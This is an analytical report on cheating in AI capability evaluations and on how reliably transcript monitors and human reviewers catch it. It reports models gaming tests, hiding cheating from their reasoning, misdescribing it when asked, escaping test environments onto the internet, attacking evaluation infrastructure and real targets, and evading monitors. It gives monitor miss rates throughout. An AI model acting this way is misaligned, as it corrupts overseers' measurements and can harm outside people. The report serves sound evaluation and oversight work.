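CAISI may publish fewer evaluations in future. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) described a reported order to stop publishing capability reports on leading models. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments appeared the following month, but in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described CAISI as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. CAISI still produces guidance for other evaluators,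 and on 24 November it requested public comment on a new draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

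## UK AISI's study of cheating, and how well transcript checks work

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of how often models try to cheat in its cyber evaluations. AISI also said that people review the transcripts behind its published results and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated the scores. How much readers can rely on this depends on how much cheating transcript checks miss. METR didn't report this for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, nor did CAISI for its search of past tests, but several other studies have tried to measure it.

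### How often models tried to cheat

AISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required them to find a flag in a simulated environment, for example by reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a security flaw. Each task had a defined scope and rules, and AISI did not prompt any model to cheat. A monitor read all the reasoning and actions in each run, in order, and labelled both the run and its individual actions.

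AISI presents the results in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Decoder gives the number of runs only for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475. The other percentages also fit whole numbers of runs out of 475 (60, 54, 43 and 37), so AISI probably ran each model 475 times. With samples of that size, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

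The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for answers, sometimes combining several methods in one run. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

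AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. In the research on impossible tasks that CAISI cited, by contrast, more capable models generally cheated more. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more. The test matters too. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, but it did not have the highest rate in AISI's tests. An evaluator therefore can't assume that another evaluator's cheating rate applies to its own runs.

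These rates include attempts that failed. AISI does not report how many attempts led the grader to record a pass, and CAISI found that attempts were far more common than successes. Readers can therefore infer little from GPT-5.4's 14.1% rate about how much cheating would have raised its score.

AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated its false-negative rate by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified. The post doesn't include that estimate.

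### Asking the model or reading its reasoning

AISI also examined two simpler ways to detect cheating. One was to ask the model whether it had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Models did not reliably acknowledge their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged an attempt, it often described it as allowed. AISI says this may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding, which is plausible because CAISI found its own task rules unclear.

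AISI also looked for signs of cheating in the models' written reasoning. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7, which sets how much reasoning it writes, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning. It also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

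A check of the reasoning alone would therefore have missed at least 87% of the Opus 4.7 cases and 40% of the Sol cases that AISI's monitor found. A publisher that relied on this method, or on asking the model, should say so, because readers may otherwise assume the check was much more sensitive than it was.

The model's actions are better evidence. METR's monitors detected cheating about as well when the model's reasoning was hidden from them, although METR had few suitable runs for this comparison. Cheating usually leaves traces in the commands or code, so an outside evaluator can look for it without access to the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning did make the monitors worse at detecting sandbagging, which may show up only there.

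### AISI's assurance about its published scores

AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure cheating hasn't inflated its estimates. To the best of its knowledge, no model in its reported results has "successfully cheated", which it defines as cheating without being caught.

AISI uses an unusual definition of successful cheating, which excludes any cheating it catches. If a model copies a flag from a website and the grader records a pass, but a reviewer notices and strikes out the pass, the model did not cheat successfully under this definition. AISI's assurance could therefore be true however many passes were cheated, as long as AISI caught them. AISI also can't know about the cases it missed, so the assurance amounts to saying that it dealt with every case it found. AISI accepts that this guarantee has limits and warns that its methods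 may become less effective as models become more capable.

AISI fully answers only one of the five disclosure questions, the one about what counts as cheating. It partly answers who or what did the reviewing. People reviewed transcripts, and AISI says it can often detect cheating by combining their work with tools such as the monitor. It doesn't say which runs people read, how much they might miss, how many cheated passes they found, or how its scores changed as a result.

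It especially matters which runs people read because there are so many. AISI's earlier exercise covered 6,390 transcripts. If they averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two working years, to read them all. AISI reports that staff read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and then used automated searches to look for particular problems.

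Reading failed runs uncovered a serious fault. One model had refused to do the task in about 30% of its runs. Staff noticed that many of its transcripts were unusually long, and found that it had used the flag-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 runs, often to submit an apology. But reading only failed runs cannot show whether a model cheated in the runs it passed.

Automated searches can be cheap. AISI paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 search 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. At that price, searching all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100. AISI only spot-checked the accuracy of these searches, and said a statistical test would have been better. Its July assurance does not meet its own recommendation that evaluators publish the results of their integrity checks and expect others to do the same.

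Readers also can't learn much about a particular evaluation from a general assurance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The July post doesn't give the number of passes reviewers struck out for this model, or specify whether the cheating rate it reports covers the runs in that evaluation.

AISI has given more detail about a review it did after an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub during an evaluation. It stopped the related evaluations and reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading. It found 19 problem cases in 10 of the runs. If each capability report included a similar statement, readers would know which runs AISI reviewed, how it reviewed them and what it found.

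### False positives and false negatives

A monitor can miss cheated runs (false negatives) and wrongly flag honest ones (false positives). Suppose a model passes 1,000 runs, 100 of them by cheating. The monitor catches 87% of the cheated runs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, the rates METR measured for its best monitor in 2025.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cheated passes | 87 | 13 |
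| 900 honest passes | 45 | 855 |

If the evaluator treats every flagged run as cheating, it will remove 132 passes, including 45 honest ones. That leaves 868 passes, when the correct number is 900. If people read the flagged runs and restore the honest ones, 913 passes remain, which is closer but still includes the 13 cheated runs that the monitor missed.

When cheating is rare, a larger share of the same monitor's flags are wrong. If the model had cheated in only 10 of the 1,000 passes, the monitor would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 50 honest ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

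A reader who knows both error rates can estimate how much cheating there really was:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of cheating caught − false-positive rate)

In the first example, this is (13.2% − 5%) / (87% − 5%), which gives the correct answer of 10%.

AISI's rates are lower bounds, as it claims, only if its monitor missed more cheating runs than the number of honest runs it wrongly flagged. AISI doesn't publish either number, or say whether people confirmed the flagged attempts. If its monitor had these error rates, the same formula would give a true rate of about 11% for GPT-5.4, compared with the reported 14.1%, and about 3% for Mythos Preview, compared with 7.8%. These aren't estimates of the real rates, because AISI used a different monitor and worked to reduce its false alarms.

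### How accurate monitors are

One objection to monitors is that they use one unreliable model to check another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a task that takes thousands of steps. That is a reason to expect monitors to be useful, but evaluators still have to test how well they work.

METR created its MALT dataset because it had begun using monitors in its evaluations but had no reliable set of examples to test them on. MALT contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the runs by hand, and METR used only those to test its monitors. They include 1,014 honest runs and 103 in which a model attempted to cheat without being told to. In most of the others, METR had instructed a model to sandbag or misbehave in a similar way.

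Each monitor read a transcript in sections and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Given one cheating run and one honest run, the best monitor, which used GPT-5, would rate the cheating run as more suspicious about 96% of the time. METR chose a cut-off that flagged 5% of honest runs, which was about as many false alarms as its staff could handle during an evaluation. With that cut-off, the best monitor caught 87% of the cheating runs.

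The 87% figure is probably too optimistic for cheating in general. METR found its examples by looking for odd scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from automated classification, so cheating that leaves no such signs is less likely to be in the dataset. METR also reports that its monitors missed a few obvious cases that it had found by other methods.

In one run, the agent had to make a program faster. Instead, it made the scoring program's clock run 1,000 times slower and described the trick in a comment in its code. A monitor using o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero and reported that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

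METR published these results in October 2025, so its current monitors may be better. But monitors using newer models did worse in a different test. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built monitors for four kinds of flaw. The most relevant to cheating was access to the answer, for example through a solution file or a later version of the code. They ran the monitors on 1,081 transcripts, and people checked 333 of them. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases and wrongly flagged 16% of the other runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. The researchers did not try to get the best possible performance from either model.

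The monitors did especially badly on CVE-Bench, the cyber benchmark on which CAISI found the most cheating. They wrongly flagged almost every run, probably because the tasks require the agent to look for things it isn't supposed to have. A monitor for cyber tests needs the scope and rules of each task, or it may flag an ordinary attack as cheating.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter method called HackDetect in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* HackDetect counts a score as misleading only if it finds evidence that a shortcut was available, that the shortcut affected the result, and that the grader gave credit for that result. The researchers tried it on 53 hand-labelled runs from a science benchmark. It flagged 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied the solution from the paper the question was based on, 2 of the 12 honest runs, and none of the 3 in which the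 agent had answered from memory.

Shao and colleagues report a precision of 0.94, meaning that 94% of the flags were correct. The figure is high partly because most of the labelled runs involved copying. HackDetect wrongly flagged 17% of the honest runs. If only one run in ten had involved copying, the same error rates would have made about two-thirds of the flags wrong. Twelve honest runs are too few to pin down the false-flag rate, but the example shows why a publisher should not report precision alone.

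HackDetect was better at distinguishing attempts from successes, which an evaluator needs to do when correcting a score. In a separate test on 21 runs, its verdict matched the human label every time. In some of these runs, the agent had opened a hidden file but not used it in its answer, and HackDetect correctly did not flag them.

| Test | What the monitor looked for | Share caught | Honest or unaffected runs wrongly flagged |
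|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 | Attempted cheating | 87% | 5% |
| Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Access to the answer | 70% | 16% |
| Mohl and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Access to the answer | 42% | 5% |
| Shao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Copying from the source paper | 76% | 17% |

The tasks and definitions differed, so the table can't be used to rank the models. In these tests, monitors missed between 13% and 58% of the cases they were meant to detect.

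High accuracy on another behaviour doesn't show that a monitor can detect cheating. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for refusals that scored 0.998 out of 1 on 400 labelled samples, using a measure that combines precision with the share of cases caught. Refusals are relatively easy to recognise, whereas a cheating agent may use the same commands as an honest one. A publisher that gives an accuracy figure should therefore say which behaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

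### How reliable human reviewers are

These tests treat the human labels as correct, and AISI's assurance also depends on human review, but there is less evidence about how accurate people are. Mohl and colleagues warn that their reviewers may have missed some cases because long transcripts full of code are hard to follow. The reviewers also reasonably disagreed about what counted as a violation. In the main test, they could see the monitors' output while labelling, which may have influenced them.

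Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, show how an agreement rate can mislead. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong answers. They used a simple automated rule to label whether each agent had checked the calculator's result. The rule's labels matched a human reviewer's on 67 of 81 runs, or 83%. But the reviewer found checking in only six runs, so labelling every run "no" would have matched the reviewer on 75.

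Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for this problem, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The rule's kappa was 0.29. Adeniji and colleagues then asked two people to label 40 randomly chosen runs without seeing any existing labels, and the kappa between those two people was also only 0.29.

Successful cheating, which this experiment didn't study, can also be rare and open to interpretation. A publisher should therefore report misses and false alarms separately instead of a single agreement rate. If several people reviewed the same runs, the publisher should also report how often they disagreed. Adeniji and colleagues recommend also giving the evidence for each label, so that others can judge the difficult cases.

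### Testing a check before relying on it

The guide by Dubois and colleagues, with contributors from AISI, CAISI and METR, recommends that people read some of the runs a monitor did not flag, since this is the only way to find what it missed. Ideally, these reviewers should not know what the monitor decided. The evaluator should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model behind the monitor. Evaluators must keep the log where the agent cannot alter it, because all of this requires an accurate log and Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that changed evaluation code to report success.

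The number of runs to read depends on how much cheating the evaluator wants to rule out. Suppose a share p of all runs involves cheating, and a reviewer recognises a share s of the cheating runs they read. The probability that the reviewer reads n random runs and finds no cheating is:

(1 − p × s)^n

Mohl and colleagues do this kind of calculation assuming that people recognise 80% of cases. If 5% of runs involved cheating, a person who read 75 would have less than a 5% chance of finding none, so a clean result would be good evidence that the rate was below 5%. A monitor that catches half of cases would need to read about 120 runs for the same assurance. To rule out a rate of 1%, a person would need to read about 370 runs, which on a small benchmark may mean every passing run.

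Measuring a monitor's false-negative rate takes more work. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful figure requires about 100 confirmed cases of cheating. If one run in ten contains a case, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100. AISI's study may make this easier for others. If it ran each model 475 times, its monitor flagged about 260 runs. Researchers could use the runs that people confirm as cheating to test other monitors, but not to find out what AISI's own monitor missed.

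An evaluator with fewer examples can at least check whether its monitor finds the known cases. Anthropic did this after Claude reached the open internet in four cyber evaluations that should have been offline. The company searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the search. This process found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Four cases are a weak test, though, because a process that missed 40% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in eight.

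## What developers' system cards say about checking transcripts

Developers publish their models' dangerous capability scores in system cards, but readers rarely see the transcripts behind them. The same card may describe checks for cheating in some tests and not in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports tests of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. On one of the four cyber benchmarks, the model being tested was also the reviewer that checked how it obtained its passes. Anthropic's accounts of the other automated tests don't describe a check.

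Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic mostly used Mythos 5.1, which has the looser safeguards, for the capability tests. Luo and colleagues' coding results show that this model sometimes cheats. Anthropic has since released a successor, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The detailed findings below are about the September card and don't show what other developers do.

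### What Anthropic reports for each test

| Test | What the model must do | Protection built into the test | Check of how the model passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known software flaw into a working attack | The flag is new, so the model can't look it up | The tested model reviews each captured flag |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as it can in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine | The grader repeats its checks under different conditions | None described |
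| OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit a flaw in open-source software | The software is fully patched, so old attacks should fail | None described |
| Firefox 147 | Turn a known crash into a working attack | A pass requires copying a secret | None described |
| Virology and DNA tasks | Plan how to obtain a virus, answer questions with images, evade DNA screening | Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards | None described |
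| RNA and virus-shell tasks | Predict or design biological sequences | The data are unpublished | None described |
| CoBench | Find the cause of a past fault at Anthropic | The files exclude the known cause | None described |

Someone may still have read the runs marked "None described." In a separate test of Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic uses a "reward-hack grader" and a monitor for escapes from the test environment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on offline monitoring during training and evaluations. Any of these may also have covered the capability tests, but the accounts of those tests don't mention them, so readers cannot tell.

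### How the ExploitGym check works

ExploitGym contains 869 real vulnerabilities: 502 in ordinary applications and libraries, 181 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model gets the vulnerable code and an input that triggers the flaw. It must build an attack that runs its own code and reads a flag stored outside the area it is allowed to access.

Models sometimes capture the flag through a different vulnerability from the one they were given. An AI agent therefore reviews every successful capture and disqualifies attacks that didn't use the intended vulnerability. This answers three of the five disclosure questions: which captures were reviewed, what reviewed them, and which attacks were disqualified.

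Anthropic reports that the check has been validated against transcripts audited by experts, but it doesn't give the results. It also used each tested model to judge its own transcripts, so the judge's error rate may change with each new model. Dubois and colleagues would recommend testing the judge again for Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a test.

There is a reasonable case for using the tested model to check its own transcripts. Working out which flaw an attack used takes skill, and an older model may fail to follow a stronger model's work. Identifying the flaw is also a narrow, factual question, which makes it easier than judging whether an action was acceptable. But a model may misread a transcript in the same way it misread the task, and AISI found models unreliable at judging their own cheating.

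Letting models judge their own captures also makes their scores harder to compare. Suppose an older and a newer model each capture 300 flags, 100 of them through the wrong flaw, so both should score 200. If the older model catches 60 of its invalid captures and the newer one catches 90, their reported scores are 240 and 210, and the newer model looks worse only because it is a better judge. If the newer model were the more lenient judge, it would score higher than the older one despite having the same number of valid captures.

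Anthropic avoided this problem in its safeguards test. After upgrading the reward-hack grader to a newer model, it reran the test on Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It could do the same on ExploitGym without new runs by having one judge review the saved transcripts of all the models.

Anthropic reports only how many attacks used the intended vulnerability, not how many captures the judge rejected, so readers can't tell how much the check changed the result. The missing number matters for judging danger because a model that ignores the flaw it was given and finds another has failed the task but may have shown a more worrying skill. With both numbers, readers could see how often this happened.

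The check also covers only one kind of invalid pass. ExploitGym draws on public vulnerability records and past competition entries, and working attacks for some of these vulnerabilities may be online. A model that copied a working attack would exploit the intended vulnerability and capture a new flag, so it would pass both tests. In its account of ExploitGym, Anthropic doesn't say whether the model had internet access.

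### Tests that prevent some kinds of cheating

Some tests need less transcript review because their design rules out certain shortcuts. ExploitBench, which CAISI also uses, awards up to 16 flags for each of its 41 vulnerabilities, for steps ranging from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. Mythos 5.1 made five attempts at each vulnerability in each of two setups, one of which automatically prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early. It achieved full code execution in 222 of the 410 runs across both setups.

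A model could try to fool a simple grader by writing into its attack a memory address that leaked during one session. ExploitBench repeats its checks with the memory arranged differently each time, so an attack that relies on a fixed address fails. Repeating the checks is better than asking a monitor to spot the trick in a transcript, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

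But it doesn't protect against copied solutions, because an attack that someone else wrote could pass every repetition. The vulnerabilities are recent, but Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, so its training data may also have covered some of them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and that OpenAI then built an internal set of 20 newer vulnerabilities because of concerns about contamination. Newer vulnerabilities make both memorised and looked-up answers less likely, whereas a transcript check mostly finds looked-up ones. But the set is so small that, if each task were attempted once, a single invalid pass would add five percentage points to the score.

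Anthropic's two newest biology tests also rely on unpublished material. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied the data for both and scored the results. In one test, the model studies RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences. In the other, it predicts whether each of 1,000 modified shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble. In the virus-shell test, the model had no internet access and could submit its predictions only once, so it couldn't find the answers by trial and error.

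Anthropic says it is highly confident that training data did not contaminate these results. A quick transcript check could still catch an answer accidentally left in the test files, but the lack of one matters less here than it would on a test built from public vulnerabilities.

Anthropic also states clearly what help the model had. In one version of the RNA test, it gave each model eight reports from earlier attempts, with their scores. The models were meant to use these old solutions, which would be cheating in many tests. Anthropic warns against comparing those results with the human ones.

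In CoBench, a model must diagnose a fault using a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from before engineers solved it. Another model then compares its answer with the real cause. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less than that. Any later fixes left in the snapshot, like those in SWE-bench's version history, would inflate scores, so they wouldn't weaken Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short.

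### High scores on Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz

In the Firefox 147 test, Anthropic gives the model 50 categories of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 found in that version of the browser. The model has five attempts per category to turn a crash into an attack that copies a secret to another directory. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

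The prompt gives one category only as a starting point, and part of the task is to survey the available crashes and pick a promising one. A model that found one easy flaw could perhaps reuse it in many attempts, so Mythos 5.1's score doesn't show that it can exploit nearly all of the crashes. Anthropic doesn't describe a check on which crash each attack used. Reusing a flaw isn't cheating, because the task seems to allow it, but ExploitGym's judge would reject an attack that used the wrong flaw. The two scores therefore measure different things, even though both count working attacks.

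Real cheating could change the comparison between models in either direction. Luo and colleagues found cheating rates of 73% in Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5, and 11% in Fable 5.1. If those rates applied to Firefox 147, Mythos 5 would have about 60 passes without cheating and Mythos 5.1 about 218, and the gap would grow from 24 passes to 158. The actual rates on Firefox 147 may be very different, or even zero. But the example shows that when an older model cheats more, unchecked scores can understate the newer model's improvement.

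Anthropic's conclusion from the OSS-Fuzz test depends on very few runs. The test uses about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. A model earns the top score on a target by taking control of what the program does next. Mythos 5.1 did this on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13, and Opus 5 on four. Anthropic calls this a step up in the ability to develop attacks, although the three models were about equally good at finding flaws.

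Four invalid passes would erase the lead over Mythos 5. If each transcript were 10,000 words, one person could read all 34 top-scoring runs in only about three working days. Anthropic may have read them, and a sentence reporting the result would have made the claim much stronger.

### Transcripts that Anthropic examined for other reasons

Anthropic did examine how the model worked in some capability tests, but in the published examples it was trying to explain disappointing scores. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in two versions of the virus-shell test. Anthropic looked more closely, found that both models had reasoned well about potentially misleading training data, and concluded that the lower score did not show a loss of relevant ability. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, where Anthropic saw in the transcripts that Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations.

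Examining low scores makes sense because missing a dangerous capability could be a serious mistake. Anthropic took other steps for the same reason. For example, on biology tests where refusals would have lowered the score, it used an earlier version of the model without harmlessness training. But if evaluators only read transcripts when a score is surprisingly low, they will correct errors that lower scores and leave errors that raise them. The 98% result on Firefox 147 should be examined just as closely as a low score.

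Anthropic gives a much fuller account of a transcript review in its section on safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks and reported 11 possible failures of the safeguards. A review of the transcripts found that:

- one involved only finding and patching a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows
- six produced no working attack
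- four led to a working attack, but only with help from a less capable model

This gives the original count, the cases the review covered and the reasons the final result differs. It leaves out who did the review. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, because the review made its safeguards look better. Still, the same format would work well for capability scores. A developer could report 245 apparent passes, how many of them were reviewed, how many were rejected and why.

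Anthropic also discloses a faulty grader in a biology test where a model designs DNA fragments to evade the screening used by DNA manufacturers. It warns that the automatic scoring may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not produce a working virus. Luo and colleagues would call such a pass "unearned". Even without an error rate, the warning helps readers because it shows that they shouldn't put much weight on the score. Anthropic plans to stop reporting the test.

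### Reporting cheating as a behaviour

System cards often discuss cheating in their chapters on alignment, which cover whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The alignment chapter of the Anthropic card, for example, has a section on reward hacking during training. These discussions can show how inclined a model is to cheat, but not whether a particular capability score includes passes the model got by cheating.

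The newest card seems to follow the same arrangement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card in order, and the alignment topics include reward hacking during training, impossible tasks and escapes from the test environment. These are separate from the chapter on cyber capabilities.

The September card reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, which is a judgement about harm. Even a harmless escape could invalidate a score if such files contained answers.

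Anthropic's most detailed public discussion of evaluation transcripts also concerns behaviour. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The report has one chapter on the main transcript and another on the remaining eight. A reader assessing a capability score would want to know how many of the nine runs ended with the flag and whether AISI counted them as passes.

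According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August, in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the public internet during cyber evaluations and compromised a real target. The letter focuses on containment and oversight, which were the urgent problems. But a model with unexpected internet access can also search for solutions, so an incident like this should prompt a second look at the scores from the same evaluations.

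In August, Anthropic raised its published estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about behaviour in cyber evaluations. The change concerned the models' character, and Anthropic did not present it as a correction to their cyber scores.

A cheating rate can also be hard to use if nobody measures the effect of the cheating. cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about evaluation awareness in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

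Anthropic publishes some evidence on how easily Mythos 5.1 can evade a monitor. In LinuxArena, the model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Against a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, it succeeded in 22% of attempts with reasoning off and 13.9% with reasoning on. The model was told to be covert, and some failures had nothing to do with the monitor, so these figures aren't false-negative rates for cheating. They do show that Anthropic can test a monitor against a capable model and publish the result. The ExploitGym judge has no published test of this kind.

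### What the threshold decisions rest on

A missing transcript check matters most when a decision depends on the score. In two of the three domains, Anthropic now relies mainly on other evidence.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology planning tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. One invalid pass might push the first score below 0.80. But Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities and applied the same safeguards to this one, so correcting the score would probably change nothing.

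Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2 mainly because of what experts observed when working with it. Biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. They found that it presented overly optimistic plans, sometimes misrepresented published findings and rarely produced new ideas. Reviewing the automated tests for cheating would add little to this evidence. The expert ratings can be wrong for other reasons, such as the choice of experts or how well they used the model.

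Anthropic's decision on AI research also depends little on task scores. The company has stopped running its older automated tests because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. Its main evidence is that staff who used Mythos 5.1 extensively found it far from able to replace them. Anthropic also looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and found none.

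This second judgement does use benchmark scores, through an index that combines many of them into one number. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00, and Mythos 5 scored 159.46. Anthropic sees no sign of further acceleration in the trend. If older models cheated more than newer ones, though, their inflated scores would make the trend look flatter than it is, which could hide an acceleration. Anthropic mentions no adjustment for cheating where it describes the index in this card, and it refers readers to an earlier card for the method.

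METR also assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research. It had 10 business days of access, with the model's reasoning visible. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied mostly on information from the developer, here including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran three tests of its own. The findings published in the card don't mention a check for cheating in either set of results. METR did question one impressive score for another reason, which was that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks.

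Mowshowitz thinks these decisions ultimately depend on judgement, or "vibes", regardless of the numbers. He agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but disagrees with its decision on AI research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. He also asks what higher biology result would have triggered the next threshold. If a developer never specifies that result, readers can't tell whether correcting a score would have changed the decision.

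Scores matter more in cyber. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two risk tiers, where a model still needs human help to complete large operations, because it has not yet seen the model develop novel attacks. But it says the model performed well enough on the evaluations for it to add further safeguards. Cyber is also the domain where Anthropic's tests use the most public material, and where CAISI and AISI found models searching for solutions online.

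OpenAI has made the more consequential cyber decision, announcing in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical cyber threshold. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

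Evidence from real systems is less vulnerable to the usual forms of cheating. If a model reports an unknown flaw in current software, there is no published solution to copy, and other people can reproduce the attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes one such test, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several unknown vulnerabilities but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved.

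Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges in another suite at least once. This kind of score is more sensitive to cheating than an average. If a model can't solve a challenge honestly but has a 5% chance of cheating successfully on each attempt, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in 10 attempts. An evaluator that reports tasks "solved at least once" should therefore check at least one successful run for every task it counts.

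### Corrections to published scores

Developers correct their system cards, and some corrections are tiny. According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed a score on MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company fixed mislabelled figures and corrected the effort setting it had listed as Fable 5's best on another benchmark.

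The changelog for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) includes corrected values for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests after publication. It kept the original results in the main text, with an added note, and put the results from the updated tests in an appendix.

No developer in these examples lowered a dangerous capability score because it found cheating in the transcripts. The clearest such correction is still METR's, for GPT-5.4's time horizon. A developer may also make such a correction before publication, and the changelog would not show it. For ExploitGym, for example, Anthropic publishes only the count that remains after the judge's review.

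### How reporting has changed since 2025

Public comparisons of developers' reports used to focus on whether they contained results at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven developers. It found a high level of detail on biology and chemistry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with more than 10 evaluations, a moderate level for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no results for DeepSeek R1. It also noted whether developers compared their models with people or other AI systems. A developer could do well on all of these points without explaining how anyone had checked the transcripts.

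Anthropic's September 2026 card still uses the virology tasks, the questions with images and the DNA screening test from the Opus 4 report, but its two biology tests with unpublished sequences are newer. These newer tests and the move away from automated AI research tests make Anthropic's conclusions in those domains less exposed to cheating than they would be if it relied on old public benchmarks.

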